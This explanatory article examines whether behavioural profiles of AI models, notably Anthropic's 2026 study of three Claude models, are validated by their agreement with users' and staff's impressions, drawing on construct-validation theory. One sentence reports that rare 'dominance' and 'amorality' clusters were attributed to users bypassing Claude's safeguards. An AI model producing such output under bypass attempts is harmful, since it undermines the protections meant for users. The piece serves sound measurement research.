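# Validity of behavioural measures of AI models when checked against informal impressions

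## What does it mean for a measure of an AI model's behaviour to be valid?

Researchers test large language models, the text-generating systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, for tendencies such as warmth, caution, brevity and candour. They sometimes argue that a test works because it ranks model A as warmer than model B, and people who use both models had already said that A was warmer. *Claude’s values across models and languages*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, makes this argument explicitly. The conclusion is about validity, the degree to which evidence supports a stated interpretation of a score. Whether the premises support that conclusion depends on how good people's impressions are as evidence and on what else could have produced the match.

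### Behavioural profiles

A behavioural profile is a set of scores for how strongly a model shows each of several tendencies, relative to other models or to an average. Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, drew such profiles for eighteen models as radar charts, with one spoke for each tendency. They profiled the models because those with nearly the same marks on standard tests can treat users very differently. One prompt asked for help with a drone flight to the "ice wall" of Antarctica, on the premise that the Earth is flat. The nine largest models' scores for resisting such false premises ranged from 0.25 to 1.00.

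The most direct way to profile a model is to give it a questionnaire. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about habits peculiar to language models, such as adding unrequested disclaimers. He gave each item to 25 models thirty times, in a new conversation each time, and averaged the answers. Asking every model the same questions makes the models easy to compare, but the answers record how a model describes itself, not what it does.

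Constructed scenarios get closer to conduct. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) turned statements from psychological questionnaires for people into dilemmas on which a user might want advice. Each dilemma had two possible courses of action, one in keeping with the original statement and one against it. A model answered each dilemma twenty times in its own words, and its score was the share of answers that recommended the action showing the trait (for example, the empathetic action rather than the detached one). The researchers told the models to recommend only one course, so the scores describe the advice a model gives when it has to choose and leave out how often it would have hedged.

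Researchers can also label real conversations. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, extracted 3,307 distinct values from hundreds of thousands of exchanges between Claude and its users. This method captures behaviour in ordinary use, but the results also depend on what users ask. People may take different requests to different models, so a difference between two models' profiles can come from the requests rather than the models.

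The method of measurement affects the result. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that models often endorsed thinking before acting when they answered a questionnaire, but then recommended impulsive actions when given dilemmas.

Scenarios and real conversations produce more text than a research team can comfortably read, so researchers commonly use a model judge, a language model that labels or scores the outputs of the model under study. Pei and colleagues gave their judge the original prompt, the full response and a scoring rubric, and it returned a number with a written justification. How much to trust such a score depends on how difficult the judgement is. Taubenfeld and colleagues asked their judge only which of two written actions a response recommended, if either. They compared 100 randomly chosen labels with their own and found no disagreement, which still allows for an error rate of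 up to about 3 per cent.

Judging how warm a response is leaves more room for bias. Contreras lists several known biases of model judges, including a preference for longer answers and a preference for the judge's own output. In his data, the model judges' ratings of verbosity had a correlation of .87 with word count, compared with .44 for human raters. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.) Pei and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.1 as their judge, although it was also one of the eighteen models they tested, and it gave itself a perfect 1.00 for resistance to false premises. It gave Llama 3.1 405B the same score, so its own score may be fair, but the study's design can't separate merit from self-preference. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies measurement theory to model judges themselves, which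 seems right because a judge is also an instrument that needs checking.

### Reliability without validity

Warmth is a construct, an attribute that a measure is meant to capture but nobody can observe directly. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, give socioeconomic status as an example. A researcher can observe income but has to infer status from income, education, occupation and other signs. The visible signs of warmth are features of text such as encouragement, comfort, jokes, praise and exclamation marks. Whoever designs the measure has to decide which of these count and how much, and each decision is an assumption that may be wrong.

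Reliability is the degree to which repeated or parallel measurements give the same score. Jacobs and Wallach model a measurement of a person's height as the true height plus an error. If the errors are small, the readings agree closely; if the errors also average to zero, the mean of many readings approaches the true height. They illustrate unreliability with a statistical model of teaching quality that gave a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience a score of 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

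Reliability is easy to check with language models because a researcher can sample the same model repeatedly. Alexander and Kling (2026) make this point in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, but they note that a developer may replace a model without changing its name. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) also requires results to be consistent when the prompt is reworded or the tools available to the model change.

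A score can pass all of these checks and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose a "warmth" test actually counts exclamation marks. Somebody runs it twice on each of five hypothetical models, using a separate batch of conversations each time. A panel of readers then rates the warmth of each model's replies from 1 to 7.

| Model | Exclamation marks per 1,000 words, first batch | Second batch | Readers' mean warmth rating |
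|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 21 | 4 |
| B | 15 | 14 | 3 |
| C | 10 | 11 | 6 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The two counts have a correlation of .99, so the test is highly reliable, but the correlation with the readers' ratings is 0 for the first batch and .02 for the second. Model C, which the readers found warmest, is in the middle of the test's ranking. More data would not help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of each model's rate of exclamation. The test does rank A above B, as the readers do, so someone who compared only those two models would have concluded that it worked.

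Real instruments can fail in the same way. Contreras reduced his questionnaire to five tendencies, each measured with an internal consistency (a form of reliability with a maximum of 1) of at least .930. He then had 151 people rate samples of the models' writing. The average correlation between the questionnaire scores and the human ratings was .09. Noise in the ratings does not explain this, because the correlation was −.14 even for guardedness (caution and readiness to refuse), which people rated most consistently. Llama 4 Maverick's answers put it slightly below average on guardedness, while the raters put it almost two standard deviations above. These figures are rough because there were only 25 models, but the upper end of the 95 per cent interval for the average correlation was only .18.

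Contreras also counted exclamation marks as a possible sign of responsiveness (how far a model adapts to and engages with the user). The count correlated at .06 with the human ratings of responsiveness.

A count of exclamation marks is a good measure of how often a model uses them, but it is a mistake to interpret that count as a measure of warmth. For this reason, many theorists apply validity to the interpretation of a score rather than to the test. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) quotes the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

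The two faults need different fixes. If a warmth test is only unreliable, the idea behind it may still be sound, as *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) observes of measures of bias, and the researcher may need only better indicators. But if the test reliably measures something other than warmth, the researcher needs to rethink what warmth consists of.

### Face validity, criteria, convergence and the overall case

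When a warmth ranking matches what people already thought, a researcher can describe the match in several ways, and they are not equally strong.

Face validity is the weakest sense of validity and means only that the results look right. Jacobs and Wallach call it a "sniff test" and treat it as a prerequisite, since a measure with implausible results is unlikely to be valid in other ways. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) compares it to a statistical test that can reject a hypothesis but never confirm one. If a warmth test ranked a famously curt model highest, that would be a reason to doubt the test. Ranking the expected model highest doesn't show that the test measures warmth, because the exclamation-mark count might also rank that model highest.

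Saying that a measure agrees with a criterion is a much stronger claim, because a criterion is an outside standard that people already have reason to trust. Economists who ask households what they would pay for cleaner rivers would like to compare the answers with real payments. Alexander and Kling suggest that the counterpart for a language model is whether it acts as it says it would. Warmth has no accepted criterion, and a researcher who treats users' opinions as one assumes that the users are right, which is part of what needs to be shown.

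Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods that are meant to measure the same construct. Alexander and Kling looked for it by having models advise a household on a tax for better water quality. When they asked for the highest tax worth paying, Claude Haiku 4.5's median answers lay between $575 and $1,650 a year. When they asked for a yes or no vote instead, it voted yes at $3,000 every time, for a household with a lower income. At least one of the two methods was not measuring what the policy was worth to the household. They also found that two statistical estimates agreed, but gave that agreement little weight because both estimates used the same votes.

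Agreement is even weaker evidence of validity when nobody has checked the other method. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, define convergent validity as similarity to measurements from instruments that researchers have already validated. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with an unvalidated instrument can create a false sense of security. For example, two scores for a defendant's risk of reoffending will probably agree if both treat arrests as a stand-in for crimes, and the agreement hides their shared flaw.

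An informal impression is a judgement of a model's character that someone forms in ordinary use or work, without a fixed procedure, sample or scale. Agreement with such impressions does not meet Wallach and colleagues' definition of convergent evidence. It can still be stronger evidence than face validity, at least when people recorded their views before they saw any scores. A researcher who merely finds a finished ranking plausible has no more than face validity.

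Construct validity is the overall case that a score reflects the construct, and Jacobs and Wallach insist that it is always a matter of degree. For warmth, the case would have to show that the test covers comfort and encouragement as well as cheerful punctuation, and that it measures warmth rather than politeness or length. It would also include tests of whether the score predicts other behaviour. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) gives an example about sexism, where a model that endorses sexist statements in a questionnaire should also use sexist language when it writes reference letters. A match with people's impressions can be one piece of evidence among several.

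Researchers classify the kinds of validity differently, which causes some of the confusion. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) places all other kinds of validity under construct validity, while Salaudeen and colleagues keep criterion validity separate.

### Why warmth has no answer key

Arithmetic needs far less of this apparatus. Anyone can mark a model's answer to 17 × 24 against the correct answer, 408. The marks are beyond dispute, but difficulties return if they are read as a sign of mathematical reasoning, which is a construct. With warmth, even the individual marks are open to argument, because one reader may find a reply warm and another may find it ingratiating. Wallach and colleagues point out that abstract concepts have no directly observable labels on which everyone agrees, and that their meaning can differ between uses, cultures and languages.

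One response is to test for coherence instead of correctness. Alexander and Kling checked whether support for the water policy fell as the tax rose, and whether the amount the models judged worth paying grew with household income. The two newest of their six models passed every such test that could be scored, yet valued the policy at roughly four and six times the average for human respondents. The tests could not show whether these coherent answers were correct.

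People's impressions are the closest thing researchers have to an answer key for a model's warmth. They deserve more weight here than they would in arithmetic, because warmth depends partly on how a reply strikes the reader, and it would be odd to call a model warm if nobody ever found it so.

An impression can be wrong even when many people share it. Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* retells the story of Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do sums by tapping its hoof. An official inquiry in 1904 declared the ability genuine, and most of the experts believed it. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then showed that the horse failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer or kept his face out of sight, because it was using the questioner's expression to tell when to stop tapping. The match between the horse's answers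 and the questioners' had persuaded the experts, but the horse was getting its answers from the questioners. When a warmth score agrees with what users say about a model, we likewise need to know whether the users' impressions are accurate and whether they are independent of the measure.

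## What did Anthropic's study of Claude's values compare with impressions?

In its July 2026 study, Anthropic compared behavioural profiles it had drawn up of three Claude models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) with remarks about them from users, its own staff and one of its launch announcements. It concluded that the agreement suggests the method is "tracking something real about how the models actually behave". The scores agree with the description of Sonnet 4.6 as warm, but several other matches are looser, and two weaken when the three models are ranked.

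### From 3,307 values to four axes

The list of values came from *Values in the Wild*, in which Huang and colleagues counted as a value any normative consideration, such as "human wellbeing" or "factual accuracy", that appeared to influence a response to a subjective question. A value in this sense is a pattern in the text. According to The Decoder's news report on the 2026 study, *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, Anthropic again does not claim that Claude holds these values as an agent.

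The 3,307 values came from Anthropic's earlier study, which used conversations from one week of February 2025, mostly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Nobody could have picked them to suit people's impressions of the three newer models, but the list may be missing habits that only the newer models have.

For the 2026 study, the researchers sorted the 3,307 values by hand into 339 groups of similar meaning. Some near-synonyms stayed in separate groups, such as "positivity" and "positive framing", or "honesty" and "intellectual honesty". This affects the later steps, which identify values that occur together, because near-synonyms do so almost by definition. A different sorting could have produced somewhat different axes.

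Anthropic then sampled 309,815 conversations from Claude.ai, its public chat site, in which the user had set a task with no single right answer, such as deciding whether to take a new job. The conversations took place over two weeks in May 2026, according to The Decoder. Anthropic sampled equally across the three models and the site's 20 most common languages, or roughly 5,000 conversations for each pairing of model and language.

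A Claude model read each conversation and marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in Claude's responses, making about 105 million judgements. The Decoder identifies the labeller as Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study. The same process recorded the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. The labels don't show how strongly a value was expressed, so one kind sentence counts as much as a page of praise.

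Anthropic statistically adjusted the results for task, topic and user values, so that a model would not look warmer just because people brought it more personal problems. Adjusting for user values could remove some real differences between models, because a warm model may make the user warmer over a long conversation.

The last step was dimensionality reduction, which replaces many labels with a few axes by finding which labels tend to occur together. Responses that the labeller marked as warm were often also encouraging and less often rigorous, so those values fall at opposite ends of one axis. Anthropic kept four axes, and these values contribute most to each:

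- **Deference vs. Caution:** accommodation, adaptability and respect for preferences at one end; responsible guidance and harm reduction at the other.
- **Warmth vs. Rigor:** positive framing, warmth and encouragement at one end; rigor, accuracy, transparency and efficiency at the other.
- **Depth vs. Brevity:** nuance, substance and critical thinking at one end; brevity, compliance, accommodation and respect for preferences at the other.
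- **Candor vs. Execution:** honesty, intellectual humility and transparency at one end; results orientation, optimization and order at the other.

Together the four axes capture about 15 per cent of the variation between conversations that remains after the adjustments. The other 85 per cent presumably includes labelling errors and real differences that don't fit any of the axes. The procedure derives the axes from differences between conversations rather than between models, so two models could differ in a way that no axis captures. This also counts in Anthropic's favour, because the researchers did not build the axes to match differences that people already believed existed between the models.

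### Where the three models fall

A model's position on an axis is the average position of its conversations. Anthropic expresses it in standard deviations from the mean of all conversations. The standard deviation measures how widely conversations differ. In the table, the figure for Opus 4.7's rigor is an estimate, and the other figures are Anthropic's.

| Axis | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
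|---|---|---|---|
| Deference vs. Caution | Deference 0.14 | Deference 0.09 | Caution 0.24 |
| Warmth vs. Rigor | Warmth 0.17 | Rigor 0.10 | Rigor, about 0.07 (estimate) |
| Depth vs. Brevity | Brevity 0.14 | Brevity 0.08 | Depth 0.23 |
| Candor vs. Execution | no lean reported | Execution, no figure | Candor, no figure |

The three models contributed equal numbers of conversations, so their positions on an axis should add up to about zero. They do on the Deference vs. Caution axis (0.14 + 0.09 − 0.24 = −0.01) and the Depth vs. Brevity axis (0.23 − 0.14 − 0.08 = 0.01). If the same is true of the Warmth vs. Rigor axis, Opus 4.7 must lie about 0.07 toward Rigor, because 0.17 − 0.10 − 0.07 = 0.

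Opus 4.6 would then lean furthest toward Rigor, although Anthropic writes that Opus 4.7 does. The estimate uses rounded figures, but exact figures would still put it between 0.06 and 0.08. It also fits Anthropic's written description of the profiles, which lists rigor for Opus 4.6 but only caution and depth for Opus 4.7, and lists no figure below 0.08 for any model.

Two of the table's four rows are nearly the same measurement for these three models. The models score 0.14, 0.09 and −0.24 toward Deference on the Deference vs. Caution axis, and 0.14, 0.08 and −0.23 toward Brevity on the Depth vs. Brevity axis. Part of the reason may be that accommodation and respect for preferences contribute strongly to both axes. An impression that matches one axis will therefore tend to match the other, and it would be a mistake to count that as two successes.

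All the differences are small, as Anthropic acknowledges. The model used accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in deference and caution between conversations. If the positions follow a bell curve, a random conversation with Sonnet 4.6 would be more deferential than a random one with Opus 4.7 about 61 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. Someone who tried each model a few times could therefore easily get the order wrong. The gaps are nevertheless far too large to be sampling noise, because with about 103,000 conversations per model, chance would typically shift an average by only 0.003 standard deviations.

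### Comparing each impression with the scores

Anthropic cites remarks from three sources. Users of Claude.ai said that Opus 4.7 hedges its answers more often than other models. Staff described Opus 4.7 as relatively transparent, honest and humble, and Opus 4.6 as brief. The launch post for Sonnet 4.6 described it as warm, honest and prosocial. In its summary of findings, Anthropic adds that Opus 4.7 has a reputation for rigour, but it does not attribute this view to anyone. It also does not report in the article how many people made each remark or how the researchers chose which remarks to cite.

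| Model | Impression | Who held it | Closest result | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Warm | Launch post | Warmth 0.17, the highest of the three | Clear |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Honest | Launch post | No lean toward Candor reported | None shown |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Prosocial | Launch post | Comforts users without judgement | Loose |
| Opus 4.6 | Brief | Staff | Brevity 0.08, but Sonnet 4.6 scores 0.14 | Right side of the axis, wrong order |
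| Opus 4.7 | Hedges more | Users | Caution 0.24; leans toward Candor | Good, on either axis |
| Opus 4.7 | Transparent, honest, humble | Staff | Leans toward Candor; admits errors and limits | Good, but without a figure |
| Opus 4.7 | Rigorous | Not stated | Rigor about 0.07, but Opus 4.6 scores 0.10 | Only in comparison with Sonnet 4.6 |

The match on warmth is the most convincing because the word corresponds closely to the axis and Sonnet 4.6 is the only model on the warm side. Its typical behaviours, such as humour, playfulness and affirming the user's ideas, also fit. These behaviours are not separate evidence, though, because Anthropic compiled them from descriptions generated by the same labelling tool.

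The scores match the staff's impression less clearly on brevity. Opus 4.6 falls on the Brevity side, but Sonnet 4.6 scores further toward that end than any other model. The staff may still be right, because the Brevity end includes compliance and accommodation, and a model that readily goes along with requests could score there however long its replies are. Anthropic's examples are consistent with this, since Opus 4.6 tends to get straight to the point while Sonnet 4.6 adds creative elements. The Decoder also notes that brevity and depth can appear in the same conversation, so a lean toward Brevity may only mean that a model shows less depth. If either point explains the mismatch, the staff's impression is accurate and the axis does not measure brevity in the ordinary sense. Comparing the average length of each model's replies to similar requests would help show whether it is.

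Something similar may have happened with rigour. Efficiency is one of the strongest values at the Rigor end, and Opus 4.6 may have scored towards that end because it was efficient. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 is more likely to challenge assumptions and criticise users' work, which is closer to what most people mean by rigour. It is also possible that Anthropic misdescribed the order of the two models.

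The users' comment about hedging could match either of two axes, because a reply full of warnings would score toward Caution and one full of statements of uncertainty would score toward Candor. Opus 4.7 leans toward both, so the comment fits whichever kind of hedging the users meant. Anthropic does not say it decided in advance which axis each remark should match. Without such a decision, matches are easier to find, and with only three models, some would occur by chance anyway.

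"Honest" shouldn't count as a match, because honesty is one of the strongest values at the Candor end, where Anthropic places Opus 4.7 and not Sonnet 4.6. The launch post could still be right, since it describes one model on its own while the scores compare that model with two others, and all three could be honest. For the same reason, the profiles could hardly have confirmed or refuted the description.

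The written profiles contain eight figures, but the impressions Anthropic cites bear on only three of them: Sonnet 4.6's warmth, Opus 4.6's brevity and, if hedging counts as caution, Opus 4.7's caution. Opus 4.7's lean toward Depth is the second-largest figure, yet Anthropic cites nobody who found the model unusually thorough or long-winded, though such remarks may well exist.

The impressions and the scores may also describe different uses of the models. Each model's average covers 20 languages and gives English only a twentieth of the weight, whereas the impressions from staff and the launch post probably describe mainly English conversations. Claude expresses the most caution and depth in English, leans most toward rigor in English and Russian, and expresses the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic. An English speaker might therefore see larger or smaller differences between the models than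 the averages show.

The type of task also affects the comparison. AI News reported in *How does AI judge* that only 308,210 conversations in the 2025 study, about 44 per cent of the total, were subjective enough to analyse. Someone who uses Opus 4.6 mainly to write code bases their impression on work that the 2026 sample largely leaves out.

Finally, the scores are relative to the average of three Claude models, so they can't show whether any of them is warmer than ChatGPT. The summary above Tran's article in The Week, *Why AI behaves differently in different languages* (2026), credits Claude in Arabic with "greater warmth" than "other language models", but Anthropic had compared it with Claude in other languages. Anthropic cites no impressions for the comparison between languages, so the agreement between scores and impressions supports only the comparison between models.

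### What the agreement was supposed to rule out

"Something real" could mean only that the differences between the models are not noise, which is already clear from the sample size. The impressions matter for validity because people who know the models might notice if the labeller consistently mistook flattery for warmth.

The Decoder objects that the results largely match Anthropic's own descriptions, so the match is not an independent check. The objection is strongest for the launch post, because Anthropic trained the model, described it to the public and designed the measure. It is weaker for the staff, who may have formed their views by using the models, although they may also have known what the training was for. The comment about hedging is probably the most independent of the impressions, because it comes from outside the company and describes a habit that a company would be unlikely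 to advertise, but it concerns only one habit of one model.

In 2025, Anthropic compared the values in its data with the helpful, honest and harmless character it had tried to give Claude, and took the match as a sign that the training had broadly worked. That conclusion depends on the labels being sound. The 2026 argument instead starts from the assumption that the impressions are sound and concludes that the labels are too. Both arguments can be reasonable, but each needs outside support for its assumption. The 2025 data also contained rare clusters such as "dominance" and "amorality", which Anthropic suggested came from users deliberately bypassing Claude's safeguards. That may well be right, but it shows that a mismatch need not lead researchers to doubt the measure.

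The Ukrainian technology outlet Компьютерное Обозрение, in *Характер Claude змінюється залежно від мови та версії моделі* (roughly, "Claude's character changes with the language and the model version"), objects that Claude did the labelling itself. Like any model that scores its own output, Sonnet 4.6 might favour that output, for instance by labelling its usual phrasing as warm more readily than a human reader would.

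Anthropic's main article does not say whether the labelling prompt identified which model wrote each conversation. If it did, a model's reputation could have influenced the labels. Even without a name, the style of a reply might have revealed which model wrote it. The risk is probably smaller for Opus 4.7, because the version numbers suggest that it is newer than Sonnet 4.6, which would then not have learned about its reputation in training.

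The Decoder reports that Anthropic reviewed some of the labels by hand, but gives no agreement rate. Such a review should catch gross errors, such as marking "encouragement" in a reply that contains none. In the 2025 study, human reviewers judged that the extracted values accurately represented the conversations 98.8 per cent of the time. That figure is stronger evidence that the values the labeller found were correct than that it missed none. The labeller could also be accurate overall but slightly biased towards finding warmth in one model's prose over another's, and the gaps between the models are small enough for such a bias to matter.

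The other check used 800 conversations translated into eight languages. If the content stays the same and the labels change, the cause must be the labeller or the translation. Anthropic could not rule out some remaining bias of this kind, but it mainly affects comparisons between languages. Every model has the same mix of languages, so a labeller that overrates warmth in all Arabic conversations raises the three models' scores equally. Translating a conversation does not change which model wrote it, so the check can't show whether Sonnet 4.6 labels its own replies differently from those of the Opus models. Anthropic could test this by having another company's model label the same conversations. Anthropic proposes deliberately changing a model's values and checking whether the scores move as expected, which would not depend on anyone's impressions.

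## What do the standards of construct validation require?

Psychologists have worked for about eighty years on how to validate a test that has no answer key. Their main accounts disagree about what validity is and what is needed to establish it, but under all of them, a match between scores and people's impressions is not enough.

In 1947 the American psychologist Charles Mosier pointed out that his colleagues used "face validity" to mean several things, and he recommended dropping the term. Some meant that a test needed no further evidence because its questions looked relevant. Others meant that the questions were a fair sample of the ability being tested, or only that the test would seem sensible to the people taking it. All of these meanings concern how the questions look. AI researchers who find that a ranking of models looks right are judging the results instead, which is a slightly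 better check because the results could have looked wrong.

### A network of predictions

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) discussed how to validate a test of an attribute, or "construct", when no outside standard is good enough to judge the test against. They argued that such a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a set of laws that connect it to other constructs and to observations. A researcher uses the network to predict how test scores should relate to other observations, then collects data to test the predictions.

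Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test of proneness to anxiety whose scores correlate at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That result fits anxiety, but ambitious students might sweat too, so the test could be measuring academic ambition instead. Cronbach and Meehl therefore add more findings. The scores correlate at .68 with another anxiety scale, at .55 with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt thinking, and at .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the student is. Patients with an anxiety diagnosis score higher than three other groups. The scores have almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

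The fraternity brothers' ratings are the closest thing in this example to users' impressions of an AI model. They are one piece of evidence among several, and the near-zero correlations matter just as much. A network for warmth might predict that a high-scoring model offers more comfort to a grieving user, that its score falls when its instructions call for a businesslike tone, and that the score is unrelated to skill at arithmetic. Agreement with users' impressions would be one more prediction. Cronbach and Meehl give most weight to successful predictions about very different kinds of behaviour, because a rival explanation is unlikely to fit them all.

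Cronbach and Meehl also deny that an expert's impression automatically outranks a test. Suppose a psychologist believes that patients who count the dots in a printed figure are compulsively rigid, and checks this against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist has rated one easygoing patient as rigid, partly because he leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter. Counting dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity as straightening a blotter. If the psychiatrist and several tests agree, Cronbach and Meehl conclude only that they all reflect some common factor. Likewise, a match between warmth scores and users' impressions is evidence only that both reflect a common factor, which could be warmth, enthusiasm or the length of the replies.

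An unreliable impression can still be a good starting point for a measure. People first judged temperature by touch, and early thermometers were credible partly because they roughly agreed with it. Thermometers then proved more consistent than touch and revealed regularities that touch could not, such as stable melting points. Similarly, psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence test because it tended to agree with schoolteachers' judgements of their pupils, and Cronbach and Meehl say that psychologists would otherwise have discarded it. On this view, agreement with impressions is a good reason to keep developing a new behavioural measure. However, people trust thermometers because of the later findings, so a measure that has only the initial agreement does not yet deserve the same trust.

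Informal impressions have difficulty meeting two of Cronbach and Meehl's other requirements. They insist that evidence be public, and call a reference to something "observed by the writer in many clinical cases" worthless. Remarks from an unstated number of staff, such as those Anthropic cites, have a similar weakness, because outsiders can't examine them or look for remarks that point the other way. They also require fresh data whenever a researcher reinterprets a failed prediction. If users call a model brief but its replies score as wordy, a researcher might decide that the users meant "compliant". That may be correct, but the data that prompted the idea can't also confirm it.

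### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, called for both convergent evidence, meaning agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait, and discriminant evidence, meaning low agreement between measures of traits that are supposed to differ. If a warmth score correlates with brevity as strongly as with other measures of warmth, there is little reason to think it measures warmth.

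Both kinds of evidence are necessary because a score reflects the method as well as the trait. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike noticed that ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voices correlated at .63, which was far too high to be plausible. He attributed this to a halo effect, in which a rater's general opinion of a person affects every particular rating.

Campbell and Fiske therefore called for at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods, with all the correlations in one table. In the invented example below, a model judge and a panel of human raters have each scored a set of models for warmth and brevity. The figures in bold are the correlations between the two methods' scores for the same trait.

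| | Judge: warmth | Judge: brevity | Humans: warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: brevity | .45 | | |
| Humans: warmth | **.55** | .25 | |
| Humans: brevity | .20 | **.70** | .30 |

Campbell and Fiske first ask whether the same-trait correlations are clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. Whether they are clearly above zero depends on how many models the researcher tested. With 25 models, correlations of .55 and .70 would both differ significantly from zero at the usual 5 per cent level, but with ten models only .70 would.

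Each same-trait correlation should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods. The judge's warmth scores correlate at .55 with the human warmth ratings but only at .20 with the human brevity ratings, and the human warmth ratings correlate only at .25 with the judge's brevity scores, so warmth passes. Brevity also passes, because its same-trait correlation of .70 is higher than both .20 and .25. Warmth would fail if, for instance, the judge's warmth scores predicted how brief people found a model better than how warm they found it. Campbell and Fiske concede that this requirement may seem too obvious to state, but they found that published measures often failed it.

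The correlation between different traits measured by the same method is harder to exceed. The two traits correlate at .45 in the judge's scores and .30 in the human ratings. Warmth, at .55, exceeds both, though the judge's by only .10, and brevity exceeds both comfortably.

Finally, the traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method the researcher uses. Two traits have only one relationship to compare, and it is positive throughout the table, so this is a weak test. Adding candour as a third trait would make it a proper test. If the judge's warmth scores correlated more strongly with its brevity scores than with its candour scores, the human ratings should show the same order.

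Suppose the judge gives polished replies high marks for everything, which raises the correlation between its warmth and brevity scores from .45 to .65 but leaves the other figures unchanged. Warmth then fails the same-method comparison, because the judge's warmth scores correlate more strongly with its own brevity scores (.65) than with the human ratings of warmth (.55). Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two sets of scores have in common, so the judge's warmth scores share 42 per cent of their variation with its brevity scores and only 30 per cent with the human ratings of warmth. Brevity still passes, because .70 is higher than .65.

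A researcher who looked only at agreement with the human raters would miss this failure, because those values (.55 and .70) have not changed. Campbell and Fiske complained that published validity studies often reported only this kind of agreement, between two methods of measuring one trait. Anthropic's comparison of warmth scores with a launch post is a looser version of the same check.

Cronbach and Meehl describe a rough way to turn such correlations into limits on how much of a score reflects the construct. They imagine a test of creativity and define creativity as independent of knowledge. If the test correlates .40 with arithmetic knowledge, at least 16 per cent of its reliable variation is unrelated to creativity. If it also correlates .60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, they tentatively conclude that at least 36 per cent reflects creativity. The share that reflects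 creativity would then be between 36 and 84 per cent.

By the same reasoning, the judge's warmth scores in the original table would be between 30 and 80 per cent warmth, and the halo effect would lower the upper limit to 58 per cent. These limits depend on the strong assumptions that warmth is unrelated to brevity, that the judge's brevity scores contain no warmth, and that the judge and the human raters share no irrelevant preference, such as a liking for cheerful punctuation.

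The halo effect can also come from the people whose impressions serve as the check. Campbell and Fiske reprint results from a 1956 study by G. D. Mayo that measured intelligence and effort in 166 people, both objectively and through peer ratings. Peer ratings of intelligence correlated .46 with the objective measure of intelligence, but they also correlated .46 with the objective measure of effort. The two peer ratings correlated .66 with each other, although the two objective measures correlated only .10. Users who call a model warm could likewise be expressing a general liking for it. A researcher can check this only by also asking them about traits that should be unrelated to warmth.

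Campbell and Fiske treat the independence of two methods as a matter of degree. Agreement between very similar methods is evidence of reliability, and it becomes evidence of validity as the methods become more different. Their best data came from 124 trainee clinical psychologists who lived and worked in small teams for six days. The trainees rated themselves and their teammates, and assessment staff also rated them. For assertiveness, staff and teammate ratings correlated at .71, and teammate and self-ratings at .46. The staff had seen the other ratings before making their own, which may have raised the agreement, but Campbell and Fiske also point out that the staff and teammate scores each combined three people's views, which makes them more reliable. They relied mainly on the lower figure because teammates and trainees had rated separately. Employees of an AI company may be in the same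 position as the assessment staff if they have read what colleagues wrote about a model before giving their own opinion.

### Interpretation, use and cause

Samuel Messick (1989) and later Michael Kane moved attention from the test to the conclusions people draw from it. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, calls this the inferential account. On this account, a researcher states what a score means and how people will use it, then defends every step from the score to that conclusion.

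Suppose a charity wants to choose the model with the highest warmth score for a helpline. It has to assume that the judge labelled the replies correctly, that the sampled conversations resemble helpline calls, that the labelled behaviours amount to warmth, and that callers need warmth. Users' impressions mainly help the charity check whether the labelled behaviours amount to warmth. They are weak evidence of what callers need, and could mislead the charity if users experience flattery as warmth. They would be much more relevant to a company that only wants customers to find its assistant pleasant.

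Three American professional bodies in education and psychology take a similar view in the 2014 edition of their *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. As Salaudeen and colleagues report, the *Standards* tie validity to the proposed use of the scores as well as to their interpretation. They describe five sources of evidence:

- the content of the test
- the processes by which test-takers arrive at their responses
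- the internal structure of the test
- relations between scores and other variables
- the consequences of testing

Agreement with impressions is evidence about relations with other variables, but it does not show whether the scored behaviours cover all of warmth, or whether the judge responds to warmth rather than to exclamation marks. Under the *Standards*, the proposed use of a test determines which kinds of evidence matter, so not every test needs every kind.

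Freiesleben objects that the inferential account gives researchers little help in deciding what the construct is. Someone who can't say how warmth differs from politeness will struggle to defend any inference about warmth. He notes that Kane himself thought inferences about theoretical constructs usually need a nomological network, so the two approaches can work together.

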